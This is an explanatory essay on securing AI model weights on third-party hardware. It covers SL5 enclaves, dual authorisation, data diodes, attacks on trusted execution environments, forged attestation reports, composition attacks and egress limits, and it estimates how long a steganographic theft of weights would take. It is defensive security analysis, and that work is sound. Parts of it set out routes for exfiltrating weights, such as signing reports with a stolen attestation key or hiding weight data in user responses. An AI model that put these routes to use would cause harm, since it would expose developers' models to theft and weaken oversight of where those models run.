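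| Customer's premises | Customer or its contractor | Customer, within its licence | The same, and perhaps run the key service |
| Government facility | Government agency | Both, by agreement | The same, and put the machine on a network the developer can't reach |

On a customer's premises, two parties can share the device owner's role. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the "enterprise data owner" decides who may use the service and what data may enter it, while the "platform operator" runs the host machines, firmware, network and storage. Neither should see unencrypted weights or the keys that decrypt them.

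The device owner should not keep the power to request a migration. A cloud provider that can start a migration, as it can with Intel's migratable virtual machines, can choose which of its buildings the weights go to. If only the provider can start one, it can also keep the weights from leaving. A developer avoids both problems by making every request itself and releasing the key to the new site without the old host's help.

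A device's owner can also end the arrangement, a case the 2007 protocol doesn't consider. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 NVIDIA accelerators. Its owner, SpaceX, had acquired Anthropic's competitor xAI, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quoted later that month, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

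Ninety days is plenty of time to move a model and wipe the machines. A sudden cut-off would be much worse, because the developer would lose the connection it needs to order the deletion, and a competitor would have the machines with the weights still in memory. Leases help because the approved program erases the weights when renewals stop. A developer's plan for the end of a contract should work without the host's cooperation.

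### When the building's owner is the suspected thief

In its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised strong protection for certain models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this promise had to cover any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's model Claude. A senior executive at one of these companies could get staff to alter the access logs, or to redirect a new Claude instance to a machine they had prepared. Habryka wrote that a competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

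Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else. Another reply from Anthropic's side said the policy did not cover the scenario, because an update in May had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. The Anthropic side doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter, because a data centre executive can walk up to the machines.

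They also disagreed about motive. Habryka guessed a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk in the following year. Anthropic's side questioned whether such teams exist and whether executives would approve a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. A provider caught stealing would lose a great deal of business, but this commercial deterrent weakens as the weights become more valuable.

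The checks in the 2007 protocol do little against this thief, because the device owner will consent to receive the weights and the target will pass inspection if its owner leaves the approved software unchanged and attacks the chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that current hardware enclaves "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". Until better hardware exists, a developer that seriously suspects the owner of a building has to keep its weights out of that building or control who can enter it.

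### SL5 weight enclaves

Control of the building matters even when its owner is honest, because outsiders can attack over the network. In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers) in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers. Until then, this had been considered a relatively high bar for a model. A boundary made only of network software may fail against a new generation of models even if it held against the previous one.

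*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on physical barriers. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029. The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state backing. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

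The standard defines two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is not connected to any external network but can link several guarded facilities. The SL5 weight enclaves are inside it and contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training and inference. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclaves, and programmers may not work there interactively. Experiments written by AI models run outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the SL5 Network.

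Each SL5 weight enclave must be in a single facility. A developer can have several at different sites but can't connect them directly by network. The standard caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and any transfer that would exceed the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

Two rules prevent one employee from carrying out a transfer alone:

- Two-person integrity applies to the room. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest of five clearance levels needs a constant escort.
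- Dual authorisation applies to the command. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and at least one must be a weight custodian with the highest clearance.

A developer can enforce dual authorisation with cryptography, by a method called split knowledge. To split a key K between two custodians, a module generates a random number A of the same length and calculates B:

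B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. One custodian receives A and the other receives B, and A ⊕ B gives K again. Either share alone reveals nothing about K. If either custodian loses their share, the key is lost, so a developer might prefer a scheme in which any two of five custodians can recover it. Only a trusted module should combine the shares. Otherwise, whoever runs the computer that combines them gets the whole key.

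Under these rules, moving the 3.6-terabyte example model between two sites might go like this:

1. Two custodians at the first site approve the export. Signed software in the enclave encrypts the weights under a new data key and writes them to a drive.
2. The software wraps the data key for a particular trusted module at the second site. The wrapped key travels separately from the drive.
3. Couriers take the drive to the second site, where staff check its seals and the software checks a signed hash of its contents.
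4. Two custodians there approve the import, and the module unwraps the data key.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" during transport but don't specify them. The drive needs protection even though it is encrypted, because a thief could keep it and wait for the key to leak. The cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent such a leak, since a 32-byte key fits under any practical limit.

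For a single delivery, physical transport costs little. If the journey takes eight hours, the drive moves data as fast as a 1-gigabit link:

2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 28,800 seconds = 10⁹ bits per second

The human checks are less certain. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation especially important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can, and they leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. Even with dual authorisation, two colluding custodians could approve a theft. The draft also lets a company's chief security officer or site manager certify a facility, though its appendix includes doubts about the value of such self-certification. If a cloud provider owns the building, the developer should insist on certifying it, because otherwise the provider, a potential thief, could certify its own premises.

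### Long-distance links and distributed training

The wider SL5 Network can have links between facilities. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, following a US National Security Agency principle called the "Rule of Two". The first device encrypts the traffic and the second encrypts the result, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one manufacturer's firmware or key handling still has to break the other layer of encryption. Both devices must meet at least level 3 of the US government standard for cryptographic hardware.

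The pair of encryption devices protects data only while it travels between them. If an attacker has taken over a computer at one end, the devices encrypt the stolen data along with everything else and deliver it to the other end. The devices also make the link less reliable, because each should block all traffic when it fails, so the link goes down if either one breaks. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to settle how to provide backups.

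They are also unsure whether any number of such devices can secure a long-distance connection against a state. If not, bulk transfers would still have to go on physical media, which they acknowledge could "significantly constrain or preclude" training one model at several sites. They ask for evidence either way and say it may change the requirements.

The cost is high because training sites have to exchange updates constantly. After each step, every site has calculated an adjustment to each of the model's weights, called a gradient, and the sites have to combine their results. Stored at 16 bits per weight, the gradient for the example model is as large as the model itself. Suppose that a step takes 10 seconds:

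2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10 seconds = 2.88 terabits per second

A link that fast could also carry the complete weights out of the building in 10 seconds. Compressing the updates or exchanging them less often would reduce the traffic, but a link that can carry a full set of updates in a day can also leak the full weights in the same time, even if the encryption is perfect.

With one courier a day, the sites would exchange updates once every 8,640 steps. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that reinforcement learning (training a model on its own scored attempts) might work with daily exchanges by physical media. Each site could spend most of the day generating and scoring attempts on its own. For other kinds of training, a developer may have to choose between this level of security and using several sites. Serving a finished model is much easier, because each site needs the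 weights only once per version.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart also said it was an open problem whether companies could keep running models for users at all under SL5. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), RAND says they can if they accept severe restrictions. RAND proposes purpose-built facilities that run trained models and protect them against the most advanced states. It would divide each facility into strictly separated parts and control the traffic between them with data diodes and formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications.

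A data diode is a network device that can physically send data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) contrasts data diodes with firewalls, whose rules an attacker can change by exploiting a software flaw. If data can enter a system but cannot leave it, an attacker who takes over the system still cannot send its secrets out.

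A model that answers questions, however, needs an outgoing connection. The operator could use one diode for incoming prompts and another for outgoing answers, and have a separate part of the facility check the answers before they leave. Attackers then couldn't retrieve data through the incoming line, but a compromised model server could still hide small pieces of the weights in answers that pass the check.

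Diodes also interfere with the protocols for moving keys. The protocols need to send a nonce in before releasing a key, and to get signed evidence and a deletion report out. With only an inward diode, a developer could send the weights and the key but would never learn which machine received them or whether it erased them. The outgoing line would have to carry attestation evidence as well as answers, or staff would have to collect the evidence in person.

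RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Fixed software simplifies attestation because the verifier needs to approve only one version, but it also makes security flaws slow to fix and new models slow to introduce. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says developers can build them now with proven technology. However, its own next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the cost and reliability of a working facility are still unknown.

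### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI delivered its o3 model to Los Alamos, a documented case of a leading developer's weights on hardware it doesn't own. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, for researchers from three national laboratories. The weights arrived in May, in the guarded briefcases that Keating describes. Venado has no connection to the wider internet.

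According to Keating, scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and in August Los Alamos National Laboratory moved Venado to a classified network for weapons work. The move cut off some of the other research projects. The laboratory says it had always planned the move, so OpenAI probably wasn't surprised. The move still shows how much a device owner can decide after the weights arrive, including who uses them and who can reach the machine.

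Keating and the laboratory's announcement mention neither encryption nor keys. They leave open whether the briefcases contained encrypted files, who could decrypt them, and whether OpenAI can still withdraw the model. If the files were unencrypted, OpenAI gave up technical control when it handed over the briefcases. If they were encrypted and the laboratory has the key, the laboratory can decrypt them at any time.

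Dual authorisation would give the developer more control. The laboratory could hold one share of the key and a suitably cleared OpenAI employee could hold the other, so that neither could load the model alone. A trusted module would combine the shares at each restart, so if the machine crashed at night, the laboratory would have to wait for that employee. The developer could refuse the next restart, but it could not stop a model already running in memory on the government's machine.

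## Protecting weights while they are in use

Once a machine has decrypted a model's weights to run it, their safety depends on the hardware and software around them.

### The plaintext argument

Model weights have to be decrypted for use, but this doesn't rule out protecting them with methods designed for keys, because keys have to be decrypted too. To sign a message, a trusted module has to calculate with the signing key in plaintext. Nobody outside sees the key because the plaintext never leaves the chip. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls the decryption of a model in memory a "critical exposure window". A signing key also has such a window, though a much smaller one.

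The owner of model weights has to trust more hardware and software than the owner of a key in a TPM. A TPM has a fixed set of commands, whereas an inference machine runs firmware, an operating system, accelerator drivers and a serving program, and an exploitable bug in any of them could expose the weights. The TPM holds its 32-byte key on one chip, while the example model fills at least 45 accelerators that constantly exchange results. The TPM also needs its key for only a fraction of a second per signature, but *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a model service loads its weights once and keeps them in accelerator memory for as long as it runs.

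Intel gave up some security to let SGX protect more memory. The earlier design, for personal computers, protected up to 512 megabytes, and its encryption could detect tampering and the replay of old data. Server versions raised the limit to 1 terabyte but dropped both guarantees, which *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes as a step back.

The same team extracted a signing key from a server enclave while the enclave was producing a single signature. Although the key was tiny, it was exposed because the enclave kept its working data in ordinary memory modules outside the processor. A secret's exposure therefore depends more on whether it stays inside one chip than on whether it is a key. A TPM can keep its key inside the chip, but 3.6 terabytes of weights are too large for that.

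### From the processor to the accelerator

Once a machine has the data key, the weights take this route through current NVIDIA hardware:

| Place | Form of the weights | What keeps the host's operator out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's main memory | Ciphertext, under a key inside the processor | Memory encryption |
| PCIe link to the accelerator | Ciphertext | Link encryption |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | Access rules |
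| Accelerator's compute cores | Plaintext | Access rules |
| NVLink connections between accelerators | Ciphertext | Link encryption |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected along the whole route, which is true in the sense that the host's software should not be able to read them at any point. But Jain and colleagues note that only access rules protect the accelerator's memory, so anyone who reads the memory cells directly gets plaintext.

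Encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation, because the accelerators read the weights again for each token. If the example model read all its weights 20 times a second, its 48 accelerators would have to decrypt a total of 72 terabytes a second, or 1.5 terabytes a second each.

Accelerator memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes it much harder to reach than the removable memory modules next to a server's processor. But while the machine loads the model, the data key is in the processor's memory, and a thief who steals that key doesn't need to reach the accelerator's memory. The loading program should therefore erase the key as soon as it finishes, although every restart brings the key back.

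One replica of the example model spans six machines, and the cloud provider runs the network between them, so the developer has to encrypt this traffic as well. All six machines need enclaves, because any machine without one would leave the weights it handles unprotected. Jain and colleagues put the added delay from such enclaves at about 10% to 20%, and say that most inference still runs without them.

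### Gaps that the SL5 standard names

Thiergart and colleagues compared current accelerators with what SL5 would need. They found that memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation depend on the processor's enclave. An attacker who breaks that enclave can therefore undermine the accelerator's protection without attacking the accelerator itself. The draft standard calls for the accelerator to enforce its own isolation. The accelerator should cut off the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and restore access only after encrypting outgoing data.

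Physical attack is another gap, because makers of commercial accelerators exclude it from their threat models. Chip designers usually concentrate tamper protection on the part that stores the keys. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want it to cover the compute cores and memory too, since these hold the plaintext. They suggest that a chip could erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering. They also want protection against hardware backdoors added during manufacturing, and tests on a sample of the accelerators before a developer accepts a delivery.

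The last gap is that operations that are harmless individually can leak weights when combined. Suppose an accelerator accepts two signed operations. One copies a block of memory to a work area, and the other sends the work area's contents to the host as the model's output. Ordinary inference needs both. But if a compromised host orders the first for a block of weights and then orders the second, it receives those weights. Checking the signature on each operation doesn't prevent this "composition attack", because both signatures are valid.

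Thiergart and colleagues consider two remedies promising. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks the whole sequence of operations and the developer no longer has to trust the processor. The other is to combine many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and to verify that these can't leak data alone or together. A developer could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but would have to write more complicated software. New hardware features take years, so developers have to ask for them while the chip is still in design.

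These gaps remain in the vendors' newer documents. NVIDIA's reference architecture still excludes physical attacks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from August 2026, describes an attestation that still combines a report from Intel's TDX with one from the accelerator. Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The change affects key services as well as models, because products such as Fortanix's key manager run in SGX enclaves and will eventually have to move.

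### Physical attacks since 2025

In 2025, two teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could break its SGX enclaves by attaching a small device to its memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, needed less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, SecurityWeek reported. The attack extracted the machine's attestation key in 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM, from Belgian and British universities, let its inventors read and write SGX-protected memory, according to Intel (2025). KU Leuven, one of those universities, put the device's cost at under 50 euros.

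Neither team could test TDX, which uses a newer type of memory. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that works on this memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the best possible security status, and signing keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. With a stolen key, they ran AI workloads outside any enclave while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

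The price of the attack equipment has since fallen again. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts, not counting research and assembly. Earlier equipment for the newer memory was bulky and forced the server to slow down, which might have given the attacker away. The DDRop device runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes and do everything else in software.

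On machines in TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to read a running virtual machine's memory without changing that virtual machine's attestation. They also used it to make their own virtual machine report the measurements of a legitimate one, which would work even in TDX's stronger mode. DDRop showed that TDX doesn't detect replayed memory, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* had listed such detection a month earlier among the TDX properties it relied on.

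Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that such attacks are outside what their products protect against. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so servers bought today will probably stay vulnerable until they are replaced. Vendors do sometimes defend against attacks outside their stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack, which AMD also considered out of scope.

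The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer that trusts the data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that somebody has to install the device on the machine, so servers in well-guarded buildings are safer. But a model developer uses enclaves partly to avoid relying on the host's staff, who can get past the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legally compelled access as possible routes. The price of the device doesn't matter against the state-backed attacker in the SL5 standard, so protection depends on who has physical access to the server.

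Some recent attacks use only software and don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can read and change the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines or forge their attestation reports. SEV-SNP exists to protect against a malicious host, so AMD can't call one out of scope.

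None of these attacks read an accelerator's memory, and most stole keys rather than models. But a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights.

### What a thief can do with one attestation key

Suppose a thief buys a used Intel server that has never been in the developer's data centres, extracts its attestation key and obtains a copy of the encrypted weights.

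1. The thief uses an ordinary computer to ask the developer's key server for the data key.
2. The key server sends a fresh nonce.
3. The thief generates a pair of keys and writes a report that contains the nonce, the public key and the hash of the developer's approved program. The thief then signs the report with the stolen attestation key.
4. The key server finds a valid signature, the right nonce and an approved hash. It encrypts the data key under the thief's public key and sends it.

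A thief who has a processor's signing key can pass every check without running the approved program or having an enclave, even though the checks work correctly. The nonce doesn't help, because the thief can sign new reports at any time. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that a stolen key compromises only one processor's identity, but a verifier can't tell that the key behind a report is stolen. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere". According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the TEE.fail team signed a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

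Accelerator attestation doesn't stop a thief who can forge a processor report either. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Only the approved guest software ties the NVIDIA attestation to the right machine, and the thief doesn't run that software.

The developer can keep keys from reaching the used server by releasing them only to listed machines. Even for forty replicas, the list would be short. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, or checks that a machine is in a secure cloud location, and say that some blockchain projects are already introducing both. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related remedy, in which an organisation endorses the machines. If that organisation is the cloud provider, the developer is trusting the party it wanted protection from. The developer would do better to have its own staff record each chip's identity at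 installation.

A list doesn't stop an insider from extracting the key of a listed machine. It doesn't stop DDRop either, because in that attack a genuine, listed processor signs a false measurement, so the thief doesn't need to steal a key. Leases help a little, because the key server can refuse a second release to a machine whose replica is still renewing its permission. The insider then has to shut down the real replica first, and the developer can investigate the interruption. But an insider who waits for a real crash would leave less to investigate.

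The connection is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. In all seven, an attacker could let the client verify a legitimate server and then receive the client's data on a compromised one. The flaw affects deployed products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A developer therefore can't assume that the machine it has checked is the one at the other end of the connection.

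### Calculating with encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, a cloud provider could run a model without ever decrypting the weights. The developer would encrypt them under its own key, and the provider would compute on the ciphertext and get an encrypted answer. An attacker who stole an attestation key or attached a device to the memory would then learn nothing useful. But only the developer could decrypt the answers, so it would have to take part in every conversation.

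The main obstacle to homomorphic encryption is speed. Ciphertexts are much larger than the numbers they encode, and each multiplication adds noise that the machine has to remove before the result becomes unreadable. Even if homomorphic encryption improved to the point of needing only 100 times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, a replica that now needs 48 accelerators would need 4,800 to produce output at the same rate.

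Multi-party computation divides the secret between two or more parties that calculate together. Take one layer of a model, with a table of weights *W* that the machine multiplies by an input *x*. The developer splits the weights into two tables that look random on their own:

*W* = *A* + *B*

One party gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each multiplies its own table by the input, and the sum of their results is correct:

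*Ax* + *Bx* = *Wx*

So far, each party does only about as much work as a single machine would. But neither party may see both *x* and *Wx*, because every such pair gives it equations about *W*. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 independent pairs are enough to solve for all the weights. The parties therefore have to keep the inputs and intermediate results split as well, and they then have to exchange messages to compute the steps between layers, which are not simple additions.

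Suppose the model has 100 layers, each layer needs 10 rounds of messages, and a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel to the other site and back:

100 × 10 × 0.02 seconds = 20 seconds

Every token would take at least that long. A service that otherwise produces 50 tokens a second for one user would be 1,000 times slower, before counting the extra arithmetic. Serving many users at once would raise total output but not shorten anyone's wait.

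Multi-party computation also fails if the parties combine their tables. Two cloud providers might do so under pressure from the same government. The developer could keep one table itself, but it would then need about as much computing capacity as the provider, and developers use providers partly because they lack capacity.

Zero-knowledge proofs, sometimes mentioned alongside these methods, solve a different problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes them as a way to prove that a machine carried out a calculation correctly. They can hide the weights from whoever checks the proof, but the machine that produces it still needs the weights.

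### Keeping the missing pieces in the enclave

An approach with less overhead is to give the accelerator a scrambled model and keep the information for unscrambling it in a small enclave. The amount of scrambling matters. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) discusses an earlier scheme that altered only 0.002% of a model's weights, which would be 36 million of the example model's 1.8 trillion. An attacker who sorts the weights by size can spot the altered ones because they disturb an otherwise smooth curve, and then only has to retrain those weights.

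The scheme of Zheng and colleagues alters all the weights in each layer it protects. It is for convolutional networks, a type of model common in image recognition, whose weights are grouped into small filters called kernels. The scheme splits each kernel into a visible remainder and a mixture of shared pieces. A single weight shows how this works:

1. The real weight is 7. The shared pieces are 4 and 10, and the enclave keeps two secret coefficients, 0.5 and 0.2.
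2. The mixture is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, so the visible remainder is 7 − 4 = 3.
3. The accelerator gets 3, 4 and 10, along with a decoy, 6. It multiplies each of them by the input, which is 2, and returns 6, 8, 20 and 12.
4. The enclave drops the decoy's result and combines the others: 6 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 14. This is the correct answer, 7 × 2.

The accelerator performs nearly all the computation, and the enclave needs only the coefficients and the original order of the pieces. The enclave also hides each real input from the accelerator by adding random noise, and removes the noise's effect afterwards.

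Zheng and colleagues report that the best known attacks on such schemes did no better than random guessing. They also report a 16% saving in overhead compared with similar schemes, but their abstract contains a note to replace this figure with the actual value, so it deserves little weight.

The efficient version of the scheme also seems to have a weakness. It uses the same coefficients and shared pieces for every kernel in a layer, so it subtracts the same mixture from each. If it subtracts 4 from real weights of 7 and 9, the visible remainders are 3 and 5, which still differ by 2. An attacker who subtracts one visible kernel from another could therefore learn how all the kernels in a layer differ, and would then lack only the mixture they share. Zheng and colleagues mention an additional scaling step that might hide these differences, but their published algorithm doesn't include it.

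Two further limits affect frontier models. First, Zheng and colleagues assume that the enclave is perfectly secure, which the attacks of 2025 and 2026 contradict, and a thief who reads the enclave's memory can unscramble the whole model. Second, language models have a different architecture. A similar split is conceivable because most of their arithmetic is linear, but the enclave would have to process intermediate results at every layer for every token. For a model on 48 accelerators, the enclave could easily become the slowest part of the system.

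### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM leaves the weights unencrypted and hides their arrangement. Serving software normally places weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a fixed order. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which an observer of the link between processor and accelerator reconstructed a neural network without any loss. They want to make a raw copy of the memory or of the traffic much harder to interpret, using three measures:

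- CloakLM shapes the traffic on the link so that an observer captures less, and less useful, data.
- It shuffles the weights within and between layers, so the order of access no longer reveals the structure of the model.
- It scatters the physical memory pages that hold the weights, so neighbouring pages no longer belong together.

The serving program has a map of the real arrangement and runs the model as usual. Jain and colleagues tested the system on LLaMA and Qwen language models. They report that it barely slows the models and strongly resists attacks that copy memory or intercept traffic. It works with common serving software and needs no special hardware, so a developer could use it on accelerators that have no confidential mode.

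The stated aim of shuffling the model's memory pages is "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is a fair description. With 2-megabyte pages, the example model would fill 1.8 million of them, and a map with 4 bytes per page would take up about 7 megabytes. A thief who copied both the pages and the map would have the entire model. Even without the map, the thief would have every weight and unlimited time to put the pages in order. Pages from the same layer may be statistically similar, and the thief can test a guess by running part of the model. Nobody has shown that reordering the pages is as hard as breaking a cipher.

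CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system, firmware and hypervisor are trustworthy, since any of them could read the map. It therefore protects against other customers in the same data centre and against someone who can only tap the hardware, but not against a provider that controls the host. On a machine with enclaves, a developer could use it as a second layer of protection for the accelerator's plaintext memory.

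### Machine-written proofs and trusted code

If the weights have to be in plaintext, the developer can still try to make the code around them more reliable. AI models can now write machine-checked proofs about software, as Anthropic reported in October 2026. Such a proof shows that a program has a stated property for every possible input, not just those tested. This could make it reasonable to trust more code than before, because the amount of code matters less if none of it can violate the proven properties.

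For a model server, it would be useful to prove that data from the memory holding the weights can reach a file or a network connection only through the calculation of answers. Such a proof would rule out a forgotten export function and many exploitable bugs. It could also deal with composition attacks by covering every sequence of operations that the accelerator accepts. The developer could then approve a program's hash only after checking the proof for that exact build.

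The exception for answers is necessary because a model's answers depend on its weights and can leak some information about them. The proof also covers only the code included in it. Chip makers keep much of their firmware and driver code private, so they would have to write the proofs for that code themselves or give the developer access to it.

Proofs about software don't protect against a host that physically tampers with the hardware. They assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, for example that reading from memory returns the last value written there. DDRop breaks that assumption, and it works even against a virtual machine whose software has no bugs. Proofs can still justify trusting a larger program if the hardware is sound.

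*AI Security Priorities* reports how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible remedies by importance. They placed confidential computing fourth, a tamper-resistant hardware module built specifically to hold model weights eighth, and formal verification ninth. The module would be the closest equivalent to a TPM. If it could only load weights, calculate answers and erase itself, its code might be short enough to prove correct in full. Its designers would still have to protect terabytes of memory against an attacker with physical access, tools and plenty of time.

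## Using the size of the weights as a defence

An attacker who gets past the hardware protections and reads the plaintext weights still has to move them out of the building. The example model is 3.6 terabytes, whereas a stolen 32-byte key fits in a single line of text. The developer can make the model's size a serious obstacle by limiting outbound bandwidth.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a machine or facility in a given time. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post from 2026, describes a hypothetical machine whose only outgoing wire carries 100 gigabytes a day. Even an attacker with full control of that machine would need 36 days to steal the post's example model. The limit applies to all outgoing data, so disguising the weights doesn't help the attacker. A separate device should enforce the limit, because an attacker who compromised the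 server could switch off a limit in its own software.

Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Greenblatt gave it about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to get past physical security to extract the weights, for example by carrying them out on a thumb drive. He gave it about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence, though without strong guarantees. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed egress controls among the measures protecting Claude Opus 4 against non-state attackers.

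For an SL5 weight enclave, Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempted theft. They list the cap's thresholds as an open question. They state that the cap assumes the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they require other controls where this isn't true.

The assumption is plausible for the SL5 Network, which has no public users. Most of what leaves a weight enclave there is research output, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest shrinking it by stripping the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment and letting less capable models carry it out.

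For a public service, however, Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the example model, so an attacker could send out the whole model in 29 hours under a cap just high enough to serve the customers. In a comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a reader estimated that a large data centre sends 1 to 10 terabytes of output a day and that the weights are also 1 to 10 terabytes. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a cap alone would delay the theft of a public service's weights by a few days at most.

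### How long a hidden theft takes

An attacker who replaced every response with pieces of the model would be discovered at once, because the service would stop working. Brown and colleagues model a more patient attacker, who has taken over the server but can't enter the building. This attacker opens many accounts and hides a little data in the ordinary-looking responses they receive, a practice called steganography. The number of days needed is:

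T = Mc / (ENs)

- M is the size of the model in bits, 2.88 × 10¹³ for the example.
- c is the compressed size divided by the original size, so it is 1 without compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses per day.
- s is the share of the output bits that can carry hidden data.

For text, Brown and colleagues count 5,000 words a day at six characters each, including the space, and eight bits per character. This makes E 240,000. They set N at 200,000, or 0.2% of all users, on the view that a larger number would be easy to spot. They set s at 0.1. Without compression:

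T = 2.88 × 10¹³ ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days

If the attacker first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, T falls to 188 days.

The attacker also has to avoid detection for the whole period. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any one day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^T. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%, which gives the attacker about a 0.2% chance of stealing the uncompressed weights and an 83% chance of stealing the compressed ones.

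Richer outputs help the attacker much more than compression does:

| What the average user receives in a day | Uncompressed | At 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The developer can avoid most of this increase by choosing where to put the cap. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images and sound. If the language model sends only a text description to an image generator in another part of the facility, a cap between the two can stay near the level needed for text alone. This doesn't work for a model that produces the images itself.

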